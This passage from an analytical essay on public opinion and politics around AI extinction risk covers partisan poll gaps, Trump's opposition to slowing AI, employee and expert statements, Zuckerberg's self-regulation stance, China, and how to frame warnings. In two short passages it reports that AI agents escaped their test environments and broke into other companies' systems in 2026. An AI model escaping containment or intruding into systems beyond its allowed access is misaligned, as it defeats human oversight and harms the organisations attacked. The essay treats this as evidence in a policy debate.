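The most common objection, that other priorities matter more, was partly a reaction to the wording. The statement puts AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, and many people thought that went too far. "It's not nuclear war bad", one of them wrote. Others named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to raise this objection (43.3% to 27.8%). People who object to the ranking might still support strict rules for AI companies, since they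 don't necessarily dispute the danger.

Events have weakened some of these reasons more than others. One respondent thought catastrophe was far off because Siri couldn't reliably take dictation, and several believed that a computer can only do what people program it to do. Both views are harder to hold after the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. But nothing that happened that year refutes the view that climate change is more urgent.

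Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis since, but newer polls suggest that many people still find the extinction claim hard to accept. In the October 2026 Ipsos poll, more than twice as many people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems as saw a high risk of extinction. Many people who want the pause that the pause letter demanded also want it for reasons other than extinction. Just Capital (2026) asked Americans who support a pause which concern they most wanted companies to address during it. Data privacy and security came first with 21%, while AI safety, including loss of control, got 20% and the accuracy of AI's answers got 16%.

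### Democrats, Republicans and the signers from both sides

Republicans are less worried than Democrats, but the gap depends on the question. The table uses the AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times, the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, and the Ipsos poll in The Pulse of NH.

| View, 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, October) | About 75% | Not reported | About 50% |
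| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June–July) | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| High risk that AI increases inequality (Ipsos, October) | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| High risk that AI causes human extinction (Ipsos, October) | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI (Ipsos, October) | 68% | 63% | 55% |

The gap between the parties on extinction is 16 points, about half the gap on inequality, so fear of extinction is not especially partisan. Less than half of either party considers the risk high. A majority of Republicans also think the government has done too little to regulate AI, so they disagree with the president they mostly support.

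The party gap may be fairly new. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that in a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. That question was only about what could happen, so it was easy to say yes. In late May 2026, YouGov found a gap of only five points on whether AI was moving too fast, compared with about 25 points in AP-NORC's October poll. Between the two polls, Trump spoke out strongly against slowing down AI, and some Republicans may have followed him, though the pollsters' different methods may also explain some of the difference.

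The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried to prevent this kind of split by recruiting signers from both sides for its superintelligence statement. Briefly's *AI experts push to pause superintelligence* notes that they ranged from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. There is no sign that anyone has measured the effect. FLI published a poll with the statement, but it can't show the effect because the interviews ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025, more than two weeks before the statement came out (FLI, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The party gap a year later doesn't prove that the mixed list failed, since the gap could have been wider without it.

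Researchers could test whether Bannon's signature makes a difference by showing Republicans the superintelligence statement with his name, with Rice's name or with neither, and comparing how many agree. If his name had no effect, campaigners could stop seeking such signatures. Whatever the result, the statement might not answer the objection that matters most to Republicans. They are more likely than Democrats to say that economic growth and competition with countries like China are highly important, and the statement does not address how a prohibition would bind China.

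### The president

Trump has heard the warnings. He has called them a "hoax", and on 26 September 2026 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and the same day he signed the White House accord with six technology companies.

The two positions are compatible because the accord covers controls and audits and doesn't require anyone to slow down. A politician can want auditors at a powerful company without believing that its products might kill everyone, and if the auditors do their work well, his reasons hardly matter. His disbelief would matter more if a company ignored the accord. Because the accord is voluntary, someone would have to decide to pressure the company, and a president who thinks the danger is a hoax has little reason to do so.

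Politicians on both the left and right disagree with Trump. Senator Bernie Sanders and Bannon have both called for federal action, though little had come of their calls by late September. Trump's position also seems unpopular with the public, since 67% of adults told AP-NORC they disapproved of how he was handling AI. But few thought either party would handle it better, so his opponents may not gain many votes from the issue.

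### Who signed inside the companies

*Pacing the Frontier* spread unevenly among AI engineers. The launch-day copy lists 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from everywhere else, including Microsoft, Amazon and Thinking Machines. Anthropic accounted for 47% of the signatures, although Google is a far larger company.

Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI who signed the letter were agreeing with their employers, which both endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The 62 signatures from Meta are more interesting because Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company, disagrees with much of the letter's outlook. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports that on the day the letter launched, he argued in a newspaper that what matters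 is who gets access to superintelligence, and assumed that somebody will build it. His chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter. We can't tell whether it changed the minds of Zhao and his colleagues or let them say what they already thought.

A much smaller group signed the superintelligence statement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, none of them company leaders. Nobody at Meta or xAI had signed. Nine months later, more than 1,100 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*. AI had advanced a good deal by then, but the later text's demands are also much weaker.

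Dean Ball's signature suggests that the wording affected who signed. In 2025 he criticised the superintelligence statement because its signers hadn't explained how a moratorium would work. In July 2026, as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He may not have changed his mind, since *Pacing the Frontier* asks governments to develop the tools he had said were missing.

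Many employees who take the danger seriously still won't call for a ban. Some think no government would carry one out competently. Others say a ban would deprive people of AI's benefits, or that computing power would build up during it and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. And some expect that if they spoke out, they would annoy their employer and lose their influence over safety. These employees have already heard the arguments for stopping, so another statement that repeats those arguments is unlikely to persuade them.

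News about what their colleagues think might help more. One capabilities researcher at Anthropic has written that they would probably quit if they thought large fractions of the staff at other labs felt as they did. Such a belief about other staff is a normative expectation in Bicchieri's sense, or a large part of one, and a list of names can change it. But the researcher doubted that people elsewhere reasoned the same way, and 191 signatures from a company as large as Google would hardly remove that doubt.

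### Why Zuckerberg sees no need for a joint slowdown

In September 2026, after Amodei's essay, Zuckerberg argued that each lab is responsible for training its models safely and has good reasons to do so (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He said that users won't want agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for harm. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. "We just did it as part of our day-to-day work", he wrote. He also said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to products that serve people, and that other labs could do the same instead of racing to build AI that improves itself.

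His second objection is about power. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that a few institutions must control it. He also says he doesn't understand why people who expect AI to make most of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it.

The commercial argument works best for products that customers can see. If an agent deletes a user's files, the user will complain or switch to a competitor. Customers can't punish a lab for taking risks with a model that only its own staff use, because they don't know about it. Liability has a limit too, since a company can't pay more than it is worth and a catastrophe could cost far more.

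Meta also has an interest in the outcome. Platformer (2026) reports that Meta has created four political action committees to fight state regulation of AI and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. Zuckerberg may believe that companies can regulate themselves, but he would have a reason to say so even if he didn't.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, takes a similar view. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he considers safety a matter of engineering, because people build AI systems and can therefore control them. The 8.8% in Rethink Priorities' analysis who expected humans to stay in control shared this view. The break-ins of 2026 count against it, because engineers had built both the agents and the test environments that failed to contain them. Huang could answer that better engineering would have contained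 them, and OpenAI's later repairs partly support that.

Huang and Zuckerberg are closer to accepting a norm against reckless deployment than their opposition to a slowdown suggests. Huang says companies should not release products they aren't confident are safe. Zuckerberg supports independent evaluators and has delayed a model himself. But both reject an agreement between companies about the pace of development. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg instead leaves it to each company to make its technology safe. He might sign a statement that asked only for outside tests before deployment, though he would probably want Meta to decide what counts as passing.

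### China

The Chinese scientists who took part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are well connected. They include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. President Xi Jinping wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work in teaching and research. The letter shows that Yao has standing with the government, but it was not about AI risk and doesn't show that Xi shares his concerns.

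FLI checked eight developers and found that the only company leader who had signed the superintelligence statement was Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai. Nobody at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed. Zhang's signature suggests that the warnings have reached at least one Chinese chief executive. It is much weaker evidence of how his company behaves, since Z.ai was among the companies that missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework.

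Public pressure may matter less in China than in the United States. A February 2023 KPMG study, reported by Axios, found that 86% of people in China were confident in the government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise their government. But if most people do trust it to deal with AI, scientists who want restraint have more to gain from persuading officials than from campaigning publicly.

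The U.S. and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The United States calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters and The Express Tribune. An incident channel could help each side learn about accidents, but it doesn't oblige either to hold back a model. The dialogue also slightly weakens Trump's argument that slowing down would give China an advantage, because talks are the most obvious way to find out whether China would slow down too.

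### Whether people believe companies that warn about their own products

When the head of an AI company says that AI could kill everyone, listeners can take it as an honest warning, as a boast about how powerful the product is, or as a request for rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Amodei's critics have accused him of seeking such rules. Zuckerberg expressed a milder version of the same suspicion when he asked why anyone would rush to build something they fear.

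Surveys show a lot of distrust but don't show which interpretation people choose. In the 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 82% of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. In a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, described in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. But Gallup asked about businesses in general, and many of them buy AI from the companies that issue the warnings rather than developing it themselves.

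Distrust of AI companies can make their warnings more convincing or less. People who think a company would say anything to sell its product may believe it when it admits the product is dangerous, as a smoker might believe a tobacco firm that warned about cancer. But unlike a cancer warning, a warning that AI could take over the world also advertises the product, because a model that powerful sounds capable of useful work such as accounting.

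The July employee letter has some of this problem. Its force depends on workers speaking for themselves, but two of the companies endorsed it, and OpenAI helped shape the wording. A suspicious reader could see it as a company document with employees' names on it. Such readers may find signers' later actions more persuasive. For example, Jacob Coxon signed the letter in July, then left Anthropic in September and gave up the shares he would have received.

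A pause may not win back people who have already lost trust. Just Capital asked Americans whether a pause would raise their trust in AI. Of those who said it would make no difference, 43% explained that they would still distrust AI, and 23% that they already trusted it. Those who distrust AI might still support a law, because a law doesn't require them to trust the companies.

Researchers haven't yet tested how much it matters who gives a warning about AI. The closest comparison is a YouGov poll from spring 2023 that asked about the pause in three ways. One version mentioned the more than 1,000 technology leaders who had signed, and another included a short statement of the opposing view. Support ranged only from 58% to 61%. If that is a good guide, mentioning the signers or the critics makes little difference to support. But most respondents were probably inclined to support a pause anyway,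 and knowing who signed might matter more to people who weren't.

### Whether to lead with extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, whose authors work for campaign and policy organisations, argues that people who want AI regulated should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Its main evidence is the test in which messages about jobs and children did best and messages about extinction did worst. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each person therefore saw each message about three times. A message scored well if people often picked it as the most likely to make them act and seldom as the least likely.

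Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. According to the paper's summary, messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but the detailed results rank them fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. In the test, concrete warnings about jobs and children did better than appeals to consensus. That is a bad sign for expert statements, which appeal to consensus and are mostly about extinction.

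This kind of test can only rank messages against each other. If the jobs message persuaded 25% of people to sign a petition and the extinction message persuaded 20%, extinction would rank last despite having persuaded one person in five. The researchers also asked people what would make them act, but didn't observe whether they did. In their focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them to politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

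According to the paper, concern about everyday harms will probably create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. That may happen with some rules, such as independent testing. But a politician who hears from thousands of voters about jobs is likely to offer them retraining or unemployment benefits, and neither would stop a company from deploying a dangerous model internally.

People who defend talking plainly about extinction worry about a different audience, the officials who hear AI researchers' cautious optimism about technical progress and conclude that the experts have the situation under control. They argue that a researcher who thinks the whole industry should stop should say so even if no government is about to stop it, because officials make better decisions on many smaller matters when they understand how serious the danger is. Sceptics inside the labs reply that Hinton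 and others have been saying this for years, and that a few more names won't change an official's mind while most company heads won't say the same.

A campaigner who thinks AI may kill everyone but talks only about jobs may attract more supporters at first, but some of them will feel deceived if they later learn what the campaigner really fears. The two messages don't have to conflict, since the same person can worry about both and say so.

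Some critics fear that the extinction warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as bias and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In every case, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

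The result is fairly good evidence against the objection where ordinary readers are concerned. It is weaker evidence for legislators and journalists, who may have time for only one AI bill or one story and have to choose between the two subjects.
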